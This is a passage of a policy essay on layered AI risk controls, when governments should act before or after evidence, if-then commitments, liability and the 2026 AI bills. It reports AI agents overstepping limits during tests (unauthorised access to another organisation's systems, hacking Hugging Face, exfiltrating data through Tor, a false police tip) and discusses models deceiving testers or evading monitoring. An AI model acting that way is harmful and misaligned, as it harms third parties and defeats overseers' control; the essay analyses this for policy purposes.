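The distance between two layers in the chain is only a rough guide to whether they fail independently. A data filter and a DNA screening system may both use a list of known pathogens, so a new pathogen could get past both. A human reviewer and an automated monitor may watch the same model and miss different things. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers look for events that could defeat several components at once, then change the design to make those events less likely or less harmful. AI developers and regulators could do the same for each pair of layers.

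### Causes that reach the whole chain

Competitive pressure can weaken many layers at once because it affects the people who run them. A company in a race has reasons to choose cheap alignment techniques, shorten its tests and postpone security work. A government that fears falling behind another country may loosen its controls on training. DNA suppliers and hospitals have financial pressures of their own, but they are less exposed to the AI race, which is a reason to value their layers. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pay for the more expensive alignment techniques, because such projects don't face the same commercial pressure.

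A sudden jump in capability can make every layer outdated at once. Developers design tests and filters around the models they know, and infrastructure operators prepare for attacks they can foresee. If four layers each take six months to adapt, the defence as a whole still takes six months. Smaller steps between models, which Amodei's proposed waits would encourage, address this problem more directly than another filter does. Dung and Mai recommend keeping alternative alignment methods in reserve in case the usual ones stop working.

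A system that deceives its testers could mislead several decision-makers at once. The developer might release it, the regulator might approve the next training run, and infrastructure operators might see no reason to prepare. Limits on chips, screening of all DNA orders and offline backups don't depend on how the model behaved in its tests. An escaped system might eventually find a way around them, but it could not disable them just by appearing safe. Any plan to guard against deception therefore needs some layers that stay in force even after a model has passed every test.

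## Acting before the evidence or after it

A limit on chips can guard against a deceptive model only if the limit is in force before the model passes its tests. Governments therefore have to adopt some protections without good evidence that they need them. Those protections cost money and may prove useless, so it isn't obvious when a government should act early and when it should wait to learn more.

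### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee what harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, they depend on the technology, and "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming", in words that Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) quote in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?*

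Governments have acted both too early and too late. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, recalls that the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, and that governments are struggling with the harms of social media after two decades of inaction. The first mistake was easier to correct, since President Obama lifted the restrictions on federal funding in 2009. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Eguiluz and colleagues explain that he wanted governance that adapts to new evidence, which is a reason to prefer decisions that people can easily reverse.

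The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, which closely resembles Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge worried mainly that late action would be expensive. With AI, capabilities may also improve faster than researchers can study them, so harm could occur before the evidence is available. Laws take even longer to catch up than research does. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "pacing problem" for the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology.

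The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* was an example of the problem. Its contributors finished writing on 5 December 2024, and it came out the following month. In between, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had thought out of reach. The report therefore opens with a note from Bengio asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

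### Keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how the prospect of learning more should affect irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop a natural landscape. A government that may later learn how valuable the landscape is should be more reluctant to destroy it than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests, because it can still build later if it waits but cannot restore the landscape once it has built.

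The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose that publication brings a benefit of 10 if the model is safe, which is 80% likely, and a harm of 30 if it isn't. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2, which is better than never publishing. If a year of study would reveal whether the model is safe, and the delay reduces the value by 1 either way, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7. That is 5 more than publishing now, because the company can keep the model private if it turns out to be dangerous. If the company could recall the weights before they did any harm, it would have no reason to wait.

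Irreversibility can also be a reason to delay regulation. Robert Pindyck pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000) that environmental rules involve sunk costs, which favour waiting, as well as preventing permanent damage, which favours acting early. Suppose a licensing system costs 3 to build and prevents a harm of 10 that has a 20% chance of being real. Building it now loses 1 on average. Waiting to find out, and building it only if the harm is real, gains 1.4 on average, provided there is still time to prevent the harm.

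Irreversibility is therefore a reason to prefer whichever choice people can more easily undo. A restriction that expires after two years unless legislators renew it is easier to undo than a permanent agency or an open release. However, even a temporary restriction can do permanent harm. If it delays a cure, nobody can compensate the people who die in the meantime.

### Learning while a technology spreads

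Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology can cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, it does damage in the sectors that have adopted the new technology, and some of them cannot switch back to the old one.

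People learn how dangerous a technology is as time passes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology can cause a disaster and that, if it can, disasters arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year. After five years without one, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 8%, and after ten years to about 3%. The best policy is therefore usually to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as confidence in its safety grows.

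In the model, a technology that improves faster can also call for slower adoption if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. More of the benefits lie in the future, so society loses less by waiting, while the possible damage from using the technology grows. Companies will adopt it too quickly if they don't bear all the damage from a disaster. Applying the same rule to every sector helps, but it generally isn't enough, because some sectors are riskier than others.

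This supports early restrictions that governments relax as they learn. But a period without harm is reassuring only if the technology stays much the same. Five safe years with today's systems would be little evidence that a far more capable one is safe, and developers now replace their systems within months. The model is therefore more useful for deciding how widely people should use a given system than for deciding whether a company should train the next one.

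### When waiting is worthwhile

A simpler calculation shows what the choice between early and late action depends on. Suppose that acting now costs 1 and prevents a possible harm of 10, which has a 20% chance of being real. Waiting reveals whether it is real. If it is, the government can still prevent it at a cost of 1, but only with probability *q*. The expected cost of waiting is then

0.2 × [*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 10] = 2 − 1.8*q*

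Waiting is better than acting now if this is less than 1, which requires *q* to be above about 56%. The table shows how changing one assumption affects this threshold.

| Change to the example | How likely late action must be for waiting to be better |
|---|---|
| None | More than 56% |
| The harm is 100 | More than 96% |
| The harm has only a 10% chance of being real | Any chance above zero |
| Late action costs 3 | More than 71% |
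| Early action fails a fifth of the time, and nobody can then repair it | More than 33% |

Two people can therefore agree about the size and likelihood of a danger and still disagree about whether to wait. Someone who fears extinction needs to be nearly certain that late action will work, while someone who thinks early rules will be badly designed can accept a much lower chance that it will.

*q* is easy to overestimate because late action works only if people notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out in time. If each step has an 80% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, *q* is only 51%, and acting now is better.

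### How much warning the tests gave

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, and its 2026 results give some idea of how much notice governments can expect. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

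AISI then built harder tests. The hardest, a network called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to last "a lot longer". The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, models went from occasional success against a weak network to consistent success against a hardened one in less than eight months.

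The jump between models was probably less abrupt than these results suggest. An attack succeeds only if the model completes every step, so a modest improvement at each step can greatly increase the success rate. If an attack has 32 steps and the model can't retry any of them, a model that completes each step 90% of the time succeeds in 3% of its attempts, while one that completes each step 99% of the time succeeds in 72%. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, found large but less extreme gains over GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rose from 14% to 63% on its easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on its hard ones, and neither model solved any of the most difficult ones.

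A government that waits for a model's first complete success may get little warning, and could get more by tracking partial progress. Before Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 was already averaging 16 of its 32 steps.

Forecasts based on such trends have underestimated progress, however. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the next two leading models exceeded both trends. The first estimate implied that tasks would become 2.8 times as long in a year, and the second implied 5.9 times. AISI cautions that only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so its estimates for the best models are very uncertain.

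Building a test can also take about as long as the adaptation buffer lasts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in mid-2026, and Zero Energy took about that long to build. If officials start designing a test only when a new capability appears, they could use up most of the buffer before they have a result.

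The tests count against the assumption that dangerous capabilities will emerge slowly enough for governments to study each stage before the next begins, but they don't give a value for *q*. Cybersecurity is also unusually easy to measure, and defenders can still use ordinary precautions against many attacks.

### Noticing what has already happened

Late action also depends on how quickly people discover that something has gone wrong. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

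Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did little damage because they had marked it as spam and never passed it to investigators.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places the tip among several kinds of unintended action with minimal real-world impact. A company may reasonably look harder for serious incidents than for a false form, but Anthropic was also slow to find a more serious incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic found out in August, about six months after releasing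 the model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed the relevant ones. Staff came across them while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This suggests that such incidents were rare, and that the company could find them once it searched widely enough. It also means that anyone judging the model in February lacked evidence already in the company's records.

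Monitoring events as they happen can make detection much faster. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI says the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The comparison is imperfect, because sending data through Tor is more conspicuous than filling in a web form. Still, organisations can raise *q* by monitoring their systems continuously instead of searching old records. A 72-day delay would rule out a response to a danger that unfolds in a week, though it may not matter for one that builds over years.

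### Promises that take effect when evidence arrives

If-then commitments are meant to avoid a choice between acting early and waiting. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes their basic form: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay development or release if it doesn't. People who disagree about whether the capability will appear soon can still agree on what to do if it does. Bostrom's policy of basing the launch date on test results follows similar reasoning.

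Such a commitment is most useful when it leads people to prepare. In the earlier example, suppose late action has only a 50% chance of being possible. Waiting then costs 1.1 on average, slightly more than acting now. If the government spends 0.2 on tests, inspectors and a draft law, and this raises the chance to 80%, the total expected cost falls to 0.76. The conditional plan is then better than acting immediately or waiting unprepared.

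The trigger has to come early enough to complete the response before the danger arrives. One way to do this is to act when tests can no longer rule out a capability, without waiting for proof that the model has it. OpenAI took this approach with Astra. Under its framework, a model's cybersecurity capability is "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that level and had therefore expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls.

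OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating and released it. This was compatible with a rule that requires adequate safeguards, but it shows that a trigger can start a review without stopping a release, and that much depends on who judges whether the safeguards are adequate.

Developers also need to repeat their tests as a model changes. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the first version. A company that tested only the first version could have missed a trigger, even though it had not trained a new model.

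### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known if-then commitment in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), promising to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral commitment to pause.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the world could become less safe. The least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would be less able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also said that it was often unclear from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised to publish regular reports on risk.

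Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time he worried that once the clear thresholds were gone, danger might increase gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm. A more basic objection is that Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, and a commitment is meant to bind a company when keeping it becomes difficult.

A unilateral pause makes less sense the more likely a rival is to cause the harm anyway. Suppose the danger is real, the harm would be 10, and pausing would mean a loss of 1. The pause is worthwhile unless the chance that a rival causes the same harm exceeds 90%. If competition raises the loss from pausing to 5, the limit falls to 50%. Anthropic's argument is reasonable when several rivals are close behind and equally likely to cause the harm, but weak when its own model poses a danger that theirs do not.

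Anthropic could still delay training after dropping the commitment, and it says it has since postponed one run. But governments and competitors cannot plan around a pause that depends on the company's judgement at the time. Although this is one case, and a promise written into law might last longer, it is a good reason to think late action is unlikely if it relies on one company stopping voluntarily. Amodei's proposed waits between much stronger models would avoid part of this problem by binding competitors too.

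### How much evidence is enough

Deciding what counts as enough evidence is as hard for governments as for companies. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policy should in turn produce more evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more transparency, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. They do not ask governments to wait until the science is settled before doing anything.

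In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that calls for evidence can be used to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did by demanding more proof. They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to study harms that are familiar or simple to measure. A high standard of proof would therefore lead governments to neglect unprecedented dangers in particular.

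The two papers agree that governments should begin with rules that help people identify and study risks, and Casper and colleagues set out 15 goals for such rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, likewise favours "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers. These measures are relatively cheap and easy to revise, and they can reveal a danger while there is still time to act.

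The harder disagreement is about what to do until the evidence arrives. If late action is impossible, the government in the earlier example should act whenever the harm has more than a 10% chance of being real, because at 10% the expected harm (0.1 × 10) equals the cost of acting. Requiring the danger to be more likely than not would set the threshold five times too high. For a harm of 100, the right threshold would be 1%. But small probabilities are difficult to estimate, and almost any imagined disaster could meet such a low threshold. A low threshold is therefore easier to defend for cheap measures than for a halt to training.

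Governments can also decide who bears the risk when evidence is missing. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, the United States required manufacturers to run rigorous clinical trials of new drugs, as Eguiluz and colleagues recount. Under such a rule, a drug that lacks the required evidence stays off the market, so the public does not bear the risk. A similar rule would work less well for AI because a model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested. Evaluators also have only a limited set of techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A model could therefore pass every required test without its developer having shown that it was safe.

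## Do early measures help or hinder later ones?

A rule that requires testing protects people only if someone can run good tests and act on the results. Simple models of layered defence leave out this dependence because they give each measure a fixed effect whatever else is in place. In practice, one measure can make another far more useful or nearly redundant, and passing one law can make later laws easier or harder to pass.

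### Complements and substitutes

Two measures are complements if each removes a larger share of the remaining risk when the other is in place, and substitutes if each removes a smaller share.

An emergency power to halt a model and a duty to report incidents are complements, because officials often need the reports to know when to use the power and can do little about the reports without it. Filtering pathogen data out of a model's training data and filtering its answers about pathogens are partly substitutes, because a model that never learned the dangerous biology gives fewer dangerous answers for the second filter to catch. The table gives invented figures for a disaster that has a 10% chance of happening without either measure.

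| Pair of measures | Risk with the first alone | Risk with the second alone | Risk with both, if they did not interact | Risk with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency power, incident reports | 9% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 5% |
| Data filter, answer filter | 4% | 5% | 2% | 3.5% |

The emergency power and the reports remove five percentage points together, but one removes only one point by itself and the other half a point, so a government that judged them separately might reject both.

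A gate and the staff who run it are also complements. Commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the framework's gate would be only as binding as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, allowed. Funding for evaluators therefore has to come before the gate.

### Rules before harm and liability after it

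Economists who study law have long compared safety rules, which apply before any harm, with liability, which makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. Liability acts late in the chain, but the threat of it can change what a company does much earlier. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell identified four considerations that decide which works better:

- If companies know more than regulators about their risks, liability has the advantage, because it leaves them to choose their own precautions.
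- If a harm could exceed what a company can pay, rules have the advantage, because the company has no financial reason to care about the excess.
- If a company might escape a lawsuit, perhaps because nobody can trace the harm to it, rules again have the advantage.
- Liability usually costs less to administer, because courts act only after a harm, while regulators have to supervise everyone.

AI developers know their own models better than any regulator does, which favours liability, but rules are better suited to the worst harms. Victims of an engineered pandemic might never find out which model had helped the attacker, and no company could compensate them all.

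Liability would give even a very rich company too little reason to prevent a disaster that costs far more than the company is worth. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Suppose a company of that size could halve the yearly chance of a $13 trillion disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. This would save society $65 billion a year on average, but would save the company at most $6.5 billion, because it cannot lose more than it has. Fear of liability would therefore not lead it to spend $10 billion on the precaution. The actual incentive would probably be even weaker, because a disaster would probably leave the company worth much less than its present valuation, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

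Liability is more promising for harms of middling size. The largest developers might be able to pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears from rogue agents, though smaller ones could not. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes to extend liability's reach by awarding punitive damages for modest harms that could easily have been uncompensable. Courts could award these damages only if they learned about the near misses, so incident records complement liability as well.

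In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson showed why rules and liability can work better together than alone. They studied negligence, where a company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. Companies cannot be sure how much care a court will require, so they may take too little or too much. A minimum safety rule prevents the worst carelessness, while liability gives companies a reason to go beyond the minimum. Regulators can therefore set the minimum lower than they would without liability.

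This is a good argument for starting with modest rules where liability works. It does not apply to catastrophes, where liability adds little and the rule has to ensure nearly all the care that companies take. It also fails if complying with the rule protects a company from lawsuits, because a weak rule would then remove the pressure to do more than it requires. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption, is what would give a developer's other duties consequences. It also considers this liability the hardest part of the framework to define.

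### How climate policy became stricter

The places that went furthest in cutting emissions did not usually start with a carbon price, which many economists consider the cheapest way to cut them. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017), Jonas Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner found that California and the European Union supported clean technologies first and priced carbon later. The early support created companies that stood to gain from stricter policy. It also made clean energy cheaper, so stricter targets cost less.

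Michael Pahle and colleagues turned this into a method in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018), drawing on Germany and California. They first identify the barriers to a stricter policy now, such as high costs, losses for particular groups, weak institutions or the fear that other countries will free-ride. A government can then choose early measures that lower them.

In 2004 Germany guaranteed new ground-mounted solar plants more than 45 cents per kilowatt-hour. At an auction in early 2018, developers accepted less than 5 cents on average. Germany's guaranteed market contributed to this fall in price by helping manufacturers expand, though it was not the only cause. California's first renewable electricity target, set in 2002, was 20% by 2017. By 2018 legislators were willing to require 60% by 2030 and carbon-free electricity by 2045. The state's air regulator had controlled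 car exhaust for decades before it ran a carbon market.

Early choices also did damage. When the EU opened its carbon market in 2005, governments had poor data on emissions and handed out too many permits, mostly free. The price fell almost to zero in 2007. The trial produced the verified data that officials needed for tighter limits, but a new surplus built up after the financial crisis, and the EU did not begin withdrawing permits through a special reserve until 2019. In the United States, a 2005 fuel mandate strengthened a corn-ethanol industry that still defends the mandate, although researchers dispute whether the fuel helps the climate. Meckling and colleagues warned about both kinds of problem, lock-in and companies that collect more support than they need.

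The successful cases come from climate leaders, so they provide little evidence of how often a modest first step leads nowhere. They also took a long time. California took sixteen years to get from its first target to the 2018 law, and there may be less time than that for AI governance.

Another difference is that a subsidy for solar power creates companies that want more subsidies, whereas a reporting requirement mostly creates work for AI developers. The most likely new supporters of stricter AI rules are auditors, evaluators and security firms, which are small compared with the developers. Climate policy is therefore a better precedent for building data and expertise than for building political support.

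### What later controls will need

The EU's trouble with its permits shows why reporting should come before limits. A regulator that wants to cap the size or speed of AI development needs to know how much computation companies use now and how quickly their models are improving. Without this information, it could easily set a cap so high that it restricts nobody.

Outside evaluators can supply part of that baseline, and their experience remains useful if the rules change, since it can serve a licensing system, a slowdown or a court case equally well. They also make if-then commitments more credible, because someone other than the developer can judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

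The value of incident records depends on what counts as an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, with the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from 2026. The federal definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so it was better suited to catching near misses. But it left out cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, which the state laws cover. Legislators who want warnings of the most serious failures need a definition that includes both near misses and this kind of deception.

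Delay harms chip tracking more than any other measure. Suppose the number of advanced chips in use doubles every year, and tracking covers only chips sold after it begins. If it begins today, an eighth of the chips in use three years from now will be untracked; if it begins in two years, half will be. A seller's own count may not be an adequate substitute. At the Senate hearing in December, Elizabeth Warren pressed Jensen Huang on whether he had "counted every one" of the chips that Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed, as he had told Bloomberg.

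None of these measures stops a dangerous model by itself, but several different later policies would need them.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has followed something like this order. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to meet duties that include documenting their models and, for the most capable ones, assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

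The Act's weak point is that it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This made sense when legislators expected harm to come from products, but in 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' systems while their developers were testing them. Carvão and colleagues warn more generally that detailed rules for a new technology can fix early assumptions in law.

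*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Where it acts | Who tests the models | Notable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Mainly evaluation, with a power to block models | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards |
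| MONITOR Act | Release | Independent verifiers | A licence before any advanced model comes out |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Development, internal use and release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, developer liability and limits on the pace of development |

The SAFE AI Act would intervene earliest in development. Under it, CAISI could require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities, or the inputs to development, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these requirements could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so it combines rules and liability much as Kolstad and colleagues recommend.

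Its timing is much less impressive. Most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, models would by then be able to complete cybersecurity tasks about fourteen times as long as those they could complete when it became law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as seeing perhaps a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year.

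The exception is the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt models, which would start almost immediately. For well over a year, the Secretary could therefore have the power to stop a dangerous model without the embedded evaluators who might identify one, even though the two measures complement each other. The draft's sponsors could close much of the gap by starting incident reports at once, since companies can send reports before the government has trained any inspectors. The White House's SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, which might help.

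Licensing also depends on having enough competent verifiers. Until they existed, approvals under the MONITOR Act would be slow or superficial, whatever start date Congress chose. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess.

California may act sooner than Congress. On 18 November a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

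California's path looks like policy sequencing. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill. State legislators then shifted from liability towards transparency, with bills that required developers to publish their safety protocols (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, even as governments grew warier of regulation. Two years after the veto, much stronger measures are back under discussion.

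It is hard to know how much the modest laws contributed to this, but incidents probably mattered more. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, for example, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The transparency laws at least did not prevent legislators from asking for more.

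### Laws that block stronger laws

A federal law can directly hinder later measures by overriding state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping override of state laws.

Later drafts kept some of this. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation explains that it would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. A Senate draft in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden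 state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs quotes her calling the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Without such an override, an early federal law is much less risky, because states can still correct its weaknesses.

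A weak law can also use up the political will for a strong one. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation at a time when legislators were unusually willing to act.

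A calculation shows how large this effect has to be before holding out is better. Suppose a weak law would cut the risk by 20% and a strong one by 60%. Legislators can certainly pass the weak law now, or hold out for a 40% chance of the strong one. Holding out cuts the risk by 24% on average. If they pass the weak law and still have a 40% chance of replacing it with the strong one, the average cut is 36%. Passing the weak law is still better unless it lowers the chance of the strong law from 40% to below 10%.

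The answer changes if the weak law overrides state laws. If those laws already cut the risk by 10%, holding out for the strong law cuts it by 30% on average, because the state laws stay in force if the strong law fails. To do as well, the weak law must leave at least a 25% chance of passing the strong one later. Legislators who care about catastrophic risk therefore have good reason to accept a weak law that leaves states free to regulate, but much less reason to accept one that overrides state laws.

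Holding out for a stronger bill can also lose support. Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version, though Representative Lori Trahan says they are still talking. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). More than half of the voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had mattered to them. But Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto, so a bill without Republican support may never become law.

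### False security and established companies

People may relax once a law is in place, even if it protects them very little. A duty to publish a safety framework is especially easy to mistake for a duty to be safe. A company can comply by publishing a weaker framework than before, and Anthropic's dropped promise to pause shows that companies do revise their commitments. Private verifiers could create similar false confidence if developers choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed.

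Andrew Freedman of the AI policy group Fathom, who supports verifiers, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI and that verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes. Such accountability would help with frequent, visible harms but would do little about a rare catastrophe, because neither a verifier nor a developer could pay for the damage.

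Early rules can also favour the companies that helped to write them. Carvão and colleagues recount the economist George Stigler's argument that an industry with a lot at stake will usually influence its regulators more than a dispersed public can. Officials may depend on the industry's expertise, so this can happen without corruption. Compliance costs add to the advantage. An annual cost of $20 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million.

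The Great American AI Act would have exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less. This would have protected small competitors, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue, and cheaper training will let smaller companies build capable models. Capability is harder to measure than revenue, but a threshold based on it would fit the risk better.

Abiri disputes the assumption that regulation holds companies back, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty while unclear liability can paralyse a business. Abiri cites research finding that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and somewhat encouraged cleaner technology. These findings are a reason to doubt predictions of economic ruin, but an average effect on an industry is weak evidence of whether small developers survive in it.

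### Adaptation as an excuse

One worry about downstream investment is that governments and companies will use it to justify doing nothing upstream. Climate campaigners had the same fear about adaptation for years. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness", though he later changed his mind. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015), Amanda Carrico and colleagues found no evidence that learning about adaptation made people less willing to support emissions cuts.

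That is mildly reassuring about voters, but it is weaker evidence about AI companies, which gain directly if governments pay for stronger hospitals instead of restricting models.

Adaptation weakens part of the case for upstream controls. Suppose misuse of AI and loss of control each carry a 4% risk of catastrophe, and a limit on training would halve both. The limit would remove four percentage points of risk in total. If better defences first cut the risk from misuse to 1% but did nothing about loss of control, the limit would still remove 2.5 points. A developer that funds DNA screening can fairly cite that work in a debate about biological misuse, but not as a reason to relax controls on a model that might escape.

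In other cases adaptation and upstream control complement each other. For example, delaying an open release gives organisations time to patch their software. Governments could use the terms of public funding for resilience to ask developers to give notice of dangerous capabilities and to delay open releases until the organisations most at risk have had a fixed period to prepare.
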